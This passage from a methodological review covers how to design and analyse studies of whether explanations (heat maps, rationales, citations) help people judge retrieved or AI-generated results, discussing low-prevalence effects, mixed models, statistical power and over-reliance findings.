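Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when 10%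 of images or fewer contain one. Training doesn't prevent the effect, which studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also found in radiologists and airport screeners.

When people check retrieved results, wrong results are the rare targets, and missing one means accepting it. People may therefore accept a considerably larger share of wrong results in real use than in a study where half of the results are wrong.

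*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations in bias (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), with no detectable change in sensitivity. Although the researchers had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, the direction of the shift is hardly in doubt. Its true size is probably somewhat smaller than 1.80, because small studies reported the most extreme effects, which can be a sign that weaker findings went unpublished.

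Most of those studies had people search for an object within a picture. Classifying one image at a time is closer to judging a retrieved result, and the effect can be just as large in that task. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from students who sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them. Taking a majority vote of seven students increased the misses, because voting amplifies any mistake that most people make.

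An unrealistic share of errors doesn't confound the comparison if it is the same in every condition, but an explanation may have a different effect when errors are rare. If people already accept nearly every result, an explanation that makes them more willing to accept can do little further harm, while one that points out a mismatch might help more than it did in the laboratory. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. If that also applies to checking results, an explanation may help only if it gets the attention of someone who has stopped looking carefully.

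Rare errors are hard to study because they require many judgments. For each person to judge 20 wrong results, they must judge 40 results if half are wrong, 200 if a tenth are wrong, and 2,000 if one in a hundred is. A reasonable compromise is to randomly assign people to an error share as well as to an explanation, with half seeing 50% errors and half seeing 10%. If the explanation changes H and F in about the same way in both groups, the finding is more likely to hold in practice.

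### What participants know about the errors

People respond to the share of errors they expect, and they learn what to expect from instructions and feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in bias was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every judgment whether they were right. They also describe a face-matching study in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. Without feedback, people may not notice that errors are rare. In some sorting tasks, they even show the opposite effect and begin to count borderline cases as examples of the rare category.

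The students in Epping and colleagues' data got no feedback during the main task and still missed half of the cancerous cells. This is probably because the researchers had told them the share of cancerous cells before each block, so they knew it without feedback.

Instructions should therefore be the same in every condition and match what real users will know. If the system's developer publishes an accuracy figure, participants can see it too. Otherwise it is enough to tell them that some results are wrong. An analyst on a live case rarely finds out straight away whether a match was right, so a study of such work shouldn't give feedback after each judgment.

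Practice rounds need the same care, because they usually do include feedback. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images for AI training. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. The platform also mixed in images with known answers and gave feedback on those. The researchers varied whether 20% or 50% of these feedback images showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images when the feedback images were 50% cancerous. Similarly, if five of ten practice results are wrong, participants could become more suspicious than real users would be.

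### Ground truth, payment and attention

All these measures assume that the researchers know which results are right. Sometimes they can be certain. *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?* (2020) points out that researchers who collect the prints themselves know whose finger left each one, so they can prove a conclusion wrong. The hotel labels on photographs uploaded by travellers are less reliable, because someone may have tagged the wrong hotel.

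A few labelling mistakes raise the measured false acceptance rate only slightly when half of the results are wrong, but a lot when errors are rare. Suppose people accept 90% of right results and 20% of wrong ones, and 5% of the labels are mistaken. If 50 of 100 results are wrong, the measured rate is 23.5% instead of 20%. If only 10 are wrong, it is 42.5%. In that case, about 4.5 of the 90 right results are mislabelled. They make up about a third of all results labelled "wrong", and people correctly accept most of these mislabelled results. Researchers who use a realistic error share should therefore have someone recheck every result labelled "wrong".

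Payment affects how hard people look. Palod and colleagues paid for each correct judgment, which is sensible when half of the answers are wrong. If only a tenth are wrong, someone who accepts everything without reading earns 90% of the maximum bonus. Rewards also reduced the low-prevalence effect itself in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*. The payment rule should be the same in every condition and should roughly reflect how much harm each kind of error does in practice, for instance with a larger bonus for catching a wrong result and a deduction for rejecting a right one.

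Attention checks are questions meant to identify people who aren't paying attention. Stewart and Kukucka showed participants six statements about the faces they had seen and planned to exclude anyone who misjudged more than one. Only 21 of the 149 participants passed. Stewart and Kukucka kept everyone rather than rewrite the rule after seeing the data, which was the right decision. A check that 86% of people fail probably measures memory for details, and a pilot could have revealed this.

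A check must also be equally easy to pass in every condition. A question about the explanation's content can exclude only people who saw an explanation. A minimum time has a similar flaw because it removes more people from conditions that are quicker to complete, even if they worked carefully.

Online participants may also hand the task to a chatbot. If they do this equally often in all conditions, the conditions look more alike than they are, because the chatbot's judgment replaces the participant's. If people without an explanation use a chatbot more often because they need more help, the comparison becomes biased. Researchers can record when participants copy text or leave the page, ask them afterwards whether they used AI, promising to pay them whatever they answer, and repeat part of the study under supervision.

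### The hotel study and its missing participants

Wazzan and colleagues took many of these precautions when they tested heat maps on hotel matching, but their exclusions undid part of the random assignment. They recruited 54 people on a college campus and randomly assigned half to the existing TraffickCam and half to a version with a button on each result that showed a heat map. Everyone tried to identify the same four photographs, in random order and without a time limit. The researchers chose two easy and two hard photographs, judging difficulty by the number and rank of the correct matches the system returned and by a pilot with human participants.

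For each photograph, people selected the results they thought were matches and could then rank the selected hotels by confidence. The score was 1 if the correct hotel came first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third and so on, and 0 if it was missing.

| | Easy, without maps | Easy, with maps | Hard, without maps | Hard, with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (0–1) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Time per photograph | 98 s | 119 s | 162 s | 180 s |
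| Confidence (1–5) | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The heat maps had no significant effect on scores (p = .80), time (p = .42) or confidence (p = .72), and none of these effects differed significantly between easy and hard photographs. Scores on the easy photographs had almost no room to improve, because all but one person put the correct hotel first. For the hard photographs, the standard error in the paper's model implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.21 for the difference in scores, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

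The scoring also ignores some of the most important errors. Someone who lists the correct hotel first and falsely accepts four others below it still scores a perfect 1, even though an investigator would have to follow up all five.

The larger problem is who was left in the analysis. Wazzan and colleagues dropped one person from each group for not submitting results for most of the tasks. They also dropped seven people from the heat map group for never opening a heat map. That left 26 people in the group without heat maps and 19 in the group with them.

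The group without maps presumably contained about as many people who would have ignored the button, but this group had no button, so nobody could identify and remove them. The analysis therefore compares all kinds of people with only those who open heat maps. Random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable, and any difference between them could come from the type of person rather than the maps.

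Suppose, for example, that the maps have no effect, and that on hard photographs people who would open them score 0.60 while people who would ignore them score 0.80. The group without maps, with 19 people of the first kind and 7 of the second, then averages 0.65. The map group, left with only the people who opened the maps, averages 0.60, so the maps appear to hurt performance. If the people who would ignore the maps score 0.40 instead, the group without maps averages 0.55 and the maps appear to help. Either way the false effect is about 0.05, nearly as large as the 0.06 that the study found.

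The alternative is to analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to, which is called intention-to-treat analysis in medical research. It estimates the effect of offering heat maps, including to people who ignore them. The paper doesn't give separate scores for the seven excluded people. The map group would have averaged 0.50 on the hard photographs if all seven had scored 0, and 0.77 if all seven had scored 1. The group without maps averaged 0.63.

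Researchers who want the effect of actually using the maps can estimate it without dropping anyone:

$$\text{effect on people who open the maps} = \frac{\text{effect of offering the maps}}{\text{share of people who open them}}$$

In this study, 19 of 26 people (73%) opened the maps. If offering the maps had raised the average score by 0.04, the estimated gain for those who opened them would be 0.04 / 0.73, or about 0.055. This estimate assumes that the button has no effect on people who never press it, which seems plausible here.

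Wazzan and colleagues also looked at AI literacy. Participants explained in a few sentences how they thought reverse image search works, and two researchers rated the answers as showing high or low knowledge. Participants gave these answers before the experiment, so the heat maps couldn't have influenced them. On the hard photographs, the 21 people with high literacy scored significantly better than the 24 with low literacy (p = .002). The high-literacy group looked mainly at highly ranked images, with a median rank of 5 compared with 8, and opened about half as many heat maps, 4.2 per session compared with 7.9.

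People with low literacy had a median score of 0.75 with maps and 0.37 without, but the difference was far from significant (p = .84). They selected 8.1 of the system's results as matches with maps and 4.6 without. The higher number might mean more false acceptances, which the scoring would not have penalised.

Among people with high literacy, median confidence was 3 with maps and 4 without (p = .03), although the two groups scored similarly. Wazzan and colleagues suggest that the maps made knowledgeable people second-guess themselves. The exclusions could also explain the difference, because people who feel sure of their answer may be less likely to open a map, and the analysis removed people who never opened one, but only from the group with maps.

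These findings are exploratory, so they can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them. Researchers can't randomly assign literacy, so people with high literacy may also have differed in motivation or in experience with similar tasks. The subgroups had only 9 to 15 people each, and the paper reports about ten tests on them. Ten independent tests would produce at least one p-value below .05 about 40% of the time even if there were no real effects. The reported test statistics are also too large for one score per person, so the analysis must have counted each person's two hard photographs as separate observations, which tends to make p-values too small.

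Literacy may have affected the main comparison. After the exclusions, 53% of the people with maps had high literacy, compared with 42% of those without, which would have slightly favoured the maps. A follow-up could randomise people with high and low literacy separately, and keep everyone in the analysis whether or not they press the button.

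## Sample size, statistical model and how far a result generalises

Random assignment makes two groups comparable, but a difference between them matters only if it would also appear with other people and other results. If 100 people judge 40 results each, their 4,000 judgments carry less information than 4,000 independent ones would. A cautious person rejects more results than average, so that person's judgments are related. Judgments of the same result are related too, because some results, such as a blurred photograph of a generic hotel room, are hard for everyone. An analysis that ignores either relationship makes the findings look more certain than they are.

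An estimate can be much less certain when many judgments come from the same people and items than when all the judgments are independent. In *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024) analysed artificial data modelled on a real experiment, in which 106 people judged whether the speakers in 40 videos were lying. The estimated sensitivity (d′) was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.38. If all 4,240 judgments had been independent, the margin would have been about ±0.08. Most of the extra uncertainty probably comes from the videos. Some speakers look dishonest whether or not they are lying, and 40 speakers are too few for such differences to average out.

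### A model of single judgments

Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend analysing every judgment separately in one model that includes both people and items. For retrieved results, with and without an explanation, the model is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \Phi\big(b_0 + b_1E + b_2C + b_3EC + \text{person} + \text{item}\big)$$

The function Φ reverses z, so it turns a position on the normal curve back into a share: Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. E is 1 if the person sees an explanation and 0 if not. C is +½ for a right result and −½ for a wrong one. The last two terms adjust for how readily this person accepts results in general and how readily people in general accept this result. For a typical person and a typical result both are zero, which leaves four cases:

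| | Right result, z(H) | Wrong result, z(F) |
|---|---|---|
| **Without explanation** | b₀ + ½b₂ | b₀ − ½b₂ |
| **With explanation** | b₀ + b₁ + ½(b₂ + b₃) | b₀ + b₁ − ½(b₂ + b₃) |

Since d′ is z(H) − z(F), subtracting across each row gives b₂ without an explanation and b₂ + b₃ with one, so b₃ is the change in d′. The average of each row is −c. It goes from b₀ without an explanation to b₀ + b₁ with one, so b₁ is the shift towards accepting. This reading of b₁ depends on coding C as ±½. If C were coded as 1 and 0, b₁ would be the change for wrong results only and would mix bias with sensitivity.

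Without the person and item terms, the model gives a b₂ of 0.48 for the basic interface in Qu and colleagues' film study. Adding both confidence scores and highlighting gives a b₃ of 0.26 and a b₁ of −0.05, so the two features together raised sensitivity and barely changed bias.

The main question in such a study is therefore whether the explanation changes acceptance differently for right and wrong results, which is measured by the interaction b₃. While b₁ is the average of the shifts for right and wrong results, b₃ is the difference between them. The difference between two independent estimates has twice the standard error of their average, so an effect of the same size takes four times as many judgments to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.3, a study needs about 600 independent judgments if the shift is in bias and 2,400 if it is in sensitivity.

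An average effect can also hide the interaction. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 75 people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with a prediction from face recognition software. On half of the trials they also saw the software's similarity score. Accuracy was 1.1 percentage points higher with the scores, but they helped only when the prediction was right. When it was wrong, people did slightly worse with the scores, though not significantly so. The average effect was positive because the software was right about 148 of the 160 pairs, which left only 12 pairs to test the effect of the scores on wrong predictions.

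### Why eight results can't stand for all results

The person and item terms above let people and results differ in their general level of acceptance. Statisticians call these random intercepts. An explanation may also help some people more than others, or work better on some results than on others. A heat map might draw attention to mismatched stripes in one pair of hotel rooms and to identical white pillows in the next. Random slopes allow for this variation. In the notation of the statistical language R, a model for a between-participants study could be

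`accept ~ E * C + (1 + C | person) + (1 + E | item)`

Here `1 + C` lets people differ in both bias and sensitivity, and `1 + E` lets the explanation have a different effect on each result. If each person sees both conditions, the person term becomes `1 + E * C`. *A tutorial for deception detection analysis* (Vuorre and Zloteanu, 2023) provides a notebook of R code for such models.

It is easy to forget item slopes, which let the explanation's effect vary between results. When everyone judges the same results in both conditions, a result's general difficulty cancels out of the comparison, but the explanation's effect on that result does not. Suppose an explanation has no average effect on sensitivity, but its effect on acceptance varies between results with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the model's scale. In a study with four right and four wrong results, the explanation may by chance increase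 acceptance of the right ones and reduce acceptance of the wrong ones. With 400 people, an analysis without item slopes would report a significant change in d′ about 35% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Recruiting more people raises this false-positive rate, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the chance pattern in those eight results.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) explain in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that, even with the correct analysis, adding people to a study with few items raises its power (the probability of detecting an effect of a given size) only up to a limit, which can be far below 100%. They cite a review of lie-detection research in which the average study had 80 participants and only 12 people for them to judge.

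They suggest giving participants different items, which doesn't add to the time each person spends. If 30 people judge the same 15 items, the study samples 15 items, whereas giving each person a different 15 brings the sample to 450. If 450 items are hard to find, the study can split participants into three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 items, for a total of 45.

### How many people the hotel study needed

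Wazzan and colleagues calculated a sample size before their hotel experiment, which many researchers don't. They wanted an 85% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations and concluded that 50 participants would be enough. For two separate groups, the standard formula gives

$$n \text{ per group} = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 1.04)^2}{0.5^2} \approx 72$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and 1.04 to 85% power. That is 144 people in total. Fifty people would have had roughly a 40% chance of detecting the difference.

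After the exclusions, 26 people remained without heat maps and 19 with them. The smallest difference that groups of this size can detect with 85% power is

$$(1.96 + 1.04)\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{26} + \tfrac{1}{19}} \approx 0.9 \text{ standard deviations}$$

On the hard photographs, this means a gain of about 0.23 on the study's 0–1 score, which would raise the score of the group without maps from 0.63 to 0.86. Few changes to an interface have such a large effect. The calculation also treats the four photographs as the only ones of interest, so it does not show how well heat maps work on others.

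### Simulating power for the interaction

No simple formula covers yes-or-no judgments with random people, random items and an interaction exactly. Researchers can instead simulate the planned experiment many times:

1. Choose b₀, b₁ and b₂ from a pilot or an earlier study, and set b₃ to the smallest improvement worth detecting.
2. Choose how much people and results vary, including the slopes.
3. Draw random people and results with those amounts of variation, compute P(accept) for every judgment, and let the computer accept or reject with that probability.
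4. Fit the model planned for the real data and record whether the 95% interval for b₃ excludes zero.
5. Repeat 1,000 times. The share of runs in which it does is the power, to within about 2.5 percentage points.
6. Run everything again with b₃ = 0. About 5% of these runs should be significant, and a much higher share means that the analysis is wrong.

Published studies can supply some of the inputs. In Kokje and colleagues' first experiment, 94 people judged 192 pairs of faces. On a logistic scale, the variance was 1.42 between pairs and 0.34 between people. Dividing by 3.29 converts these figures roughly to the scale used here, giving 0.43 and 0.10. The experiment's model predicts correct answers rather than acceptances, so the variation between people corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 in d′. Kokje and colleagues didn't estimate slopes for the face pairs, so researchers would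 need a pilot to learn how much an explanation's effect varies between results.

An approximation is useful for narrowing down the designs before simulating them. Half of the N people see explanations, each person judges m results, half of them wrong, and the study uses q different results in total. If σ is the standard deviation of d′ between people and τ that of the explanation's effect between results, then

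$$\text{SE}(b_3) \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{8}{Nm} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{\tau^2}{q}}$$

The 8 reflects the noise in single yes-or-no answers at moderate acceptance rates. Only the first two terms shrink as N grows. With σ = 0.6 and a guess of 0.3 for τ, the chance of detecting a rise in d′ of 0.3 is roughly:

| People in total | Everyone judges the same 8 results | Everyone judges the same 40 | 40 each, drawn from 200 |
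|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 39% | 49% |
| 200 | 20% | 56% | 75% |
| 400 | 24% | 70% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 81% | over 99% |

With eight results, power could not exceed 29% however many people took part. Even that figure is optimistic, because eight results give a poor estimate of how much results vary. With 200 results, about 230 people would give 80% power. A within-participants design would need only about 90, if the explanation's effect on d′ varies between people by 0.3 and nothing carries over from one condition to the next.

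### What a null result allows

Wazzan and colleagues conclude that the explanations "had no impact" on accuracy, but a p-value above .05 only means that the data are compatible with no effect. The data are also compatible with the other effects in the 95% interval. For the hard photographs, the interval extends to a rise in accuracy from 0.63 to 0.84, which would be a worthwhile improvement.

Researchers have to decide how large a difference would be useful before they can argue that an explanation makes no useful difference. One way is to calculate how many errors a given improvement would prevent in a typical job. If people with d′ = 1 and no bias judge 1,000 results, 100 of them wrong, they accept about 31 wrong results and reject about 278 right ones. Raising d′ by 0.1 would prevent about 2 of the false acceptances and 16 of the false rejections, while raising it by 0.3 would prevent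 about 5 and 46. A developer can weigh these gains against the cost of the explanation and the time people spend reading it.

An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction. In the usual version, researchers conclude that two conditions are equivalent if the whole 90% interval lies inside the chosen limits. With limits of ±0.1 for the hotel score, the study would fail, because its 90% interval is about −0.07 to 0.19. To have an 80% chance of passing when the maps make no difference, it would need about 110 people per group, or about 430 per group with limits of ±0.05.

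Bayesian analyses can use a similar idea, called a region of practical equivalence. For example, Zloteanu and Vuorre treated changes in d′ between −0.1 and 0.1 as negligible, and estimated a 6% probability that the effect of one kind of lie-detection training fell in that range. Researchers should choose the range before they see the data, as with the limits in an equivalence test.

### Deciding on the analysis beforehand

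Preregistration means publicly recording the hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis before collecting data. It would have settled several questions in earlier experiments, such as whether to drop people who never open a heat map or group objects by how cluttered their scenes are. The plan for a study of explanations should name a single main outcome, such as b₃, and state the smallest effect worth having.

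Researchers may still depart from the plan if they say so. Kokje and colleagues had planned a standard analysis of variance for their first experiment, but used a mixed model with participants and face pairs as random factors to match the analysis of their later experiments. They declared the change and put the planned analysis in a supplement, so readers can compare the two.

Naming one main outcome matters because these studies tend to measure many outcomes, and every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. The Holm correction reduces this risk by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. Kokje and colleagues compared four conditions in pairs, which required six tests. People appeared to do better with advice labelled as 70% accurate than with no advice (p = .014). This was the third smallest of the six p-values, so the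 correction multiplied it by four, and at .056 it was no longer significant.

A study needs no correction for multiple tests if its plan counts an explanation as successful only when it passes every test, for instance by speeding up decisions without increasing false acceptance by more than a set amount. This is because a lucky result on one measure isn't enough to pass. Requiring every test to pass lowers power, however. If an explanation has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has a 64% chance of passing both.

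### From students and simulated systems to real users

Even a large and well-analysed study supports conclusions only about people and results like those it sampled. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments in their review used lay people or crowd workers, and that 7 simulated the AI. The average experiment had 309 participants, so sample size was often not the main weakness. Half of the papers reported lay participants, or tasks unrelated to participants' expertise, as a limitation.

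Simulating a system lets researchers decide exactly when it errs, but the errors may differ from those of a real system. Repeating the experiment with new participants but the same retrieved results doesn't solve this. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends a new, and often larger, sample of items for every replication. For a search engine, the natural source of these items is its own output for real queries, including the wrong results that it ranks highly.

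The other gap is that none of the participants in the hotel study was an expert image analyst. Wazzan and colleagues also note that explanations could become more useful as people get used to them. Professionals have been tested in face recognition, where the task is much the same: software returns the most similar faces from a database, and a person decides whether any is the right one.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested Australian Passport Office staff on this task. Each participant saw 180 passport photographs, each with a list of eight candidates that the software had selected from more than a million images. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the same person. Participants had 18 seconds to pick a face or answer that the person was absent.

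| | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport reviewers, who use the software daily | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Answering "absent" every time would have scored 50%. The reviewers did no better than the untrained group. This null result is informative because the 95% interval for the difference is narrow, from about −6 to 7 points. Years on the job made no detectable difference either. Similarly, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) found in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* that passport officers compared faces no more accurately than students and accepted 14% of fraudulent photographs. On this evidence, lay participants are a reasonable substitute for many of the people who do such work.

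They are a poor substitute for specialists. The examiners were about 21 points more accurate than the reviewers (95% interval roughly 7 to 35), mostly because the examiners picked fewer wrong faces; they missed the right face about as often as everyone else. Training may not be the only reason, since talented people may have chosen the job or stayed in it. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven "super-recognizers", people with exceptional natural ability, scored 76% on the same test, against 69% for examiners and 46% for students. The paper calls the first two groups equivalent because the difference was not significant (p = .31), but with so few people the interval for that difference runs from about −8 to 22 points.

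None of these experiments tested an explanation. Even if professionals are as accurate as students without an explanation, they may respond differently when given one. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* uses saliency maps and image retrieval in a hospital clinic, but it reports an improvement in the accuracy of the system's retrieval, from 77% to 84%, rather than in the accuracy of the clinicians' judgments.

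Professionals are scarce, but each can judge many results. By the approximation above, a study in which 20 analysts each judged 300 results, half with an explanation, would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a change in d′ of 0.3. In White and colleagues' first experiment, students completed 300 candidate lists in about 50 minutes. Comparing hotel rooms takes longer, so analysts would probably need several sessions.

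## Over-trust: accepting wrong results because they are explained

Even a well-designed study that finds more false acceptances with an explanation does not show why people accepted those results. Over-trust is usually suspected, but it is an attitude, which a count of false acceptances does not measure directly.

Over-trust means believing a result or a system to be more reliable than it is. Over-reliance means accepting its output when the output is wrong. Either can occur without the other. An analyst who doubts a match may still accept it because checking would take too long, while another who thinks the search engine is nearly perfect may still check every match closely. People with a strong bias towards accepting results will usually over-rely to some extent, even if the bias is justified because errors are rare.

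*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, reports an experiment in which links to sources affected people's attitudes and behaviour differently. When a language model gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links reduced the share of people who agreed with it from 78.2% to 68.2%. Yet with links, people rated these wrong answers as better justified (3.9 against 2.8 on a seven-point scale) and were more confident in their own final answers (5.4 against 4.9). Using only a questionnaire, researchers could have concluded that the links made people easier to mislead.

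### What a trust questionnaire can measure

A trust rating can't show that trust is excessive unless researchers compare it with how reliable the system is. Six out of seven is too high for a search engine that is wrong half the time and may be too low for one that is almost never wrong. It is more informative to ask people what share of the results they think were right:

$$\text{over-trust} = \text{estimated share of right results} - \text{actual share of right results}$$

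Someone who estimates that 80% of the results were right when half were over-trusts the system by 30 percentage points. But the estimate reflects a belief about the whole system, and two people with the same estimate may have accepted quite different results.

The link between trust and behaviour can also be inconsistent. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked people to make meals healthier with advice from a simulated AI. People who trusted the AI more followed more of its wrong advice about which ingredient to remove. But trust did not correlate significantly with following its right advice, or its advice on the complete swap, which also included choosing a replacement.

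### Planting wrong results

To measure over-reliance directly, researchers plant wrong results among right ones and count how many of the wrong ones people accept. But if every wrong result comes with an odd explanation, people may reject it because the explanation is odd, and the study will overstate their ability to spot errors. Researchers therefore need to cross the two factors, giving both right and wrong results a mix of correct and incorrect explanations.

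Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues did this with birds in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). For each of 12 photographs, their 136 participants named the species, saw an AI's answer with an explanation, and answered again. Each person saw three birds in each of the four combinations. For some participants, the explanation was a sentence describing the bird. For the others, it was the three images the system found most similar to the photograph, and Morrison and colleagues counted these images as correct if they showed the species the AI had named.

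The table gives the results for the image explanations. Each percentage is how often people switched to the AI's answer when either their first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. A quiz at the start separated experts from non-experts.

| AI's answer | Similar images | Example | Experts who switched | Non-experts who switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Fit the answer | "Magnolia Warbler", with three Magnolia Warblers | 56% | 91% |
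| Right | Don't fit | "Nashville Warbler", with three birds of other species | 40% | 65% |
| Wrong | Fit the answer | "Yellow-breasted Chat", with three Yellow-breasted Chats | 71% | 96% |
| Wrong | Don't fit | "Dark-eyed Junco", with three White-crowned Sparrows | 43% | 94% |

Experts were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when the images fitted it, by 16 points when the AI was right (p = .10) and by 28 points when it was wrong (p < .01). When the AI was wrong, the "correct" explanations therefore misled experts more than the incorrect ones did, because they agreed with the AI's mistake. Non-experts gave up nearly all of their right first answers whatever the images showed. With the written descriptions, whether the explanation was correct made no significant difference to how often experts kept a right answer (p = .41).

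The 28-point difference is probably real but imprecise. Experts' first answers were right about half the time, so each percentage is based on roughly 65 judgments, and the difference has a margin of error of about 16 points. Some of the ill-fitting images also showed the correct species, which may have helped experts reject wrong advice. For example, when the AI called a Tennessee Warbler an Orange-crowned Warbler, all three similar images showed Tennessee Warblers.

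A study of retrieved results should therefore record separately whether an explanation fits the system's output and whether it is good evidence for the match. For example, the heat map of the two similar bed scarves accurately reflected the similarity score but was poor evidence of a match.

Study designers can easily overlook cases where the result is right but the explanation is wrong, because accepting the result is the correct decision. *Don’t be Fooled* (2024) tested such cases in a preregistered experiment where 160 people classified buildings by architectural style. According to the summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), incorrect explanations made people less accurate both with the AI and on their own afterwards. A count of false acceptances would not capture the harm to what they learned.

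### Explanations for wrong answers

Concern about this problem predates chatbots. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that earlier studies had found gains from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the two together, so people could improve just by agreeing with it more often. Their own study used an AI about as accurate as the participants. Across three datasets, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations Considered Harmful*, use the term "white box paradox" for the danger that a persuasive explanation of wrong advice could create undeserved trust.

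Si and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 with text written by ChatGPT. Overall, people who checked claims with its explanations were about as accurate as people who read ten retrieved Wikipedia passages. Splitting the claims by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right shows a large difference:

| Accuracy | Claim only | Retrieved passages | ChatGPT's verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
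| Claims ChatGPT judged correctly | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Claims ChatGPT judged wrongly | 49% | 54% | 35% |

The claims that ChatGPT got wrong were probably harder in general, since people who read passages also did worse on them. But those people, who had not seen its verdict, reached the same wrong conclusion as ChatGPT 46% of the time, compared with 65% for people who read its explanation.

The same comparison gives a rough estimate of sensitivity and bias if agreeing with the verdict counts as acceptance, even for people who never saw it. Sensitivity (d′) is then about 0.9 with the passages and 0.7 with the explanation, while bias (c) is −0.35 and −0.76, so most of the difference is in bias.

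These numbers are uncertain because each group had only 16 people. The reported standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about 2 to 36 points for the 19-point gap between passages and explanations, and about −3 to 31 points for the 14-point gap between explanations and the claim alone, although Si and colleagues report the second gap as significant. A wrong explanation was therefore fairly likely to be worse than the passages, but it is less certain that it was worse than no help.

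Participants' comments suggest why people believed wrong explanations. Many wrote that the text looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (40.7%). Newer models' explanations probably contradict themselves less often, so readers with no other evidence would lose one of their few clues that an explanation is wrong.

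Kim and colleagues' experiment is larger and was preregistered. Each person saw one right and one wrong answer in each of four formats. The researchers counted an answer as accepted if the person's own answer matched it.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Links | Explanation and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, H | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted, F | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
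| Sensitivity, d′ (derived) | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Bias, c (derived) | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |
| Time on wrong answers | 53 s | 63 s | 83 s | 86 s |
| Rated justification of wrong answers (1–7) | 2.8 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 5.4 |

Sensitivity is negative in two columns because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. On these questions, the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible than the right one. The sensitivity levels are therefore a poor guide to ordinary questions, but the differences between columns are still informative.

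Adding an explanation to a bare answer made people readier to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. It moved c by −0.25, with a margin of roughly 0.16, and the change in d′ was well within its margin. Adding links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. It raised d′ by 0.48, with a margin of roughly 0.3, and barely changed c.

False acceptance rose 4.6 points with explanations, but the margin of error is about 6 points, so the rise is not convincing on its own. Better evidence is that acceptance rose for both right and wrong answers, with no sign that people were responding to correctness.

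Links without an explanation led to the fewest false acceptances, so a designer who mainly wants to prevent those would choose links alone. But if H and F stayed the same, adding an explanation to the links would produce more correct decisions unless more than about 43% of the answers were wrong.

### Links that few people follow

The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment led to real, relevant pages that mostly contained accurate information. Two other experiments tested how bad citations affect trust.

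In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), people asked a commercial chatbot questions and saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others random. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. They trusted answers less when they had checked the citations.

The participants who checked citations chose to do so, like those who clicked on links in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and may already have doubted the answer. If researchers told a randomly chosen half of participants to open a citation, and this lowered trust only when the citation was random, it would show that people respond to what they find.

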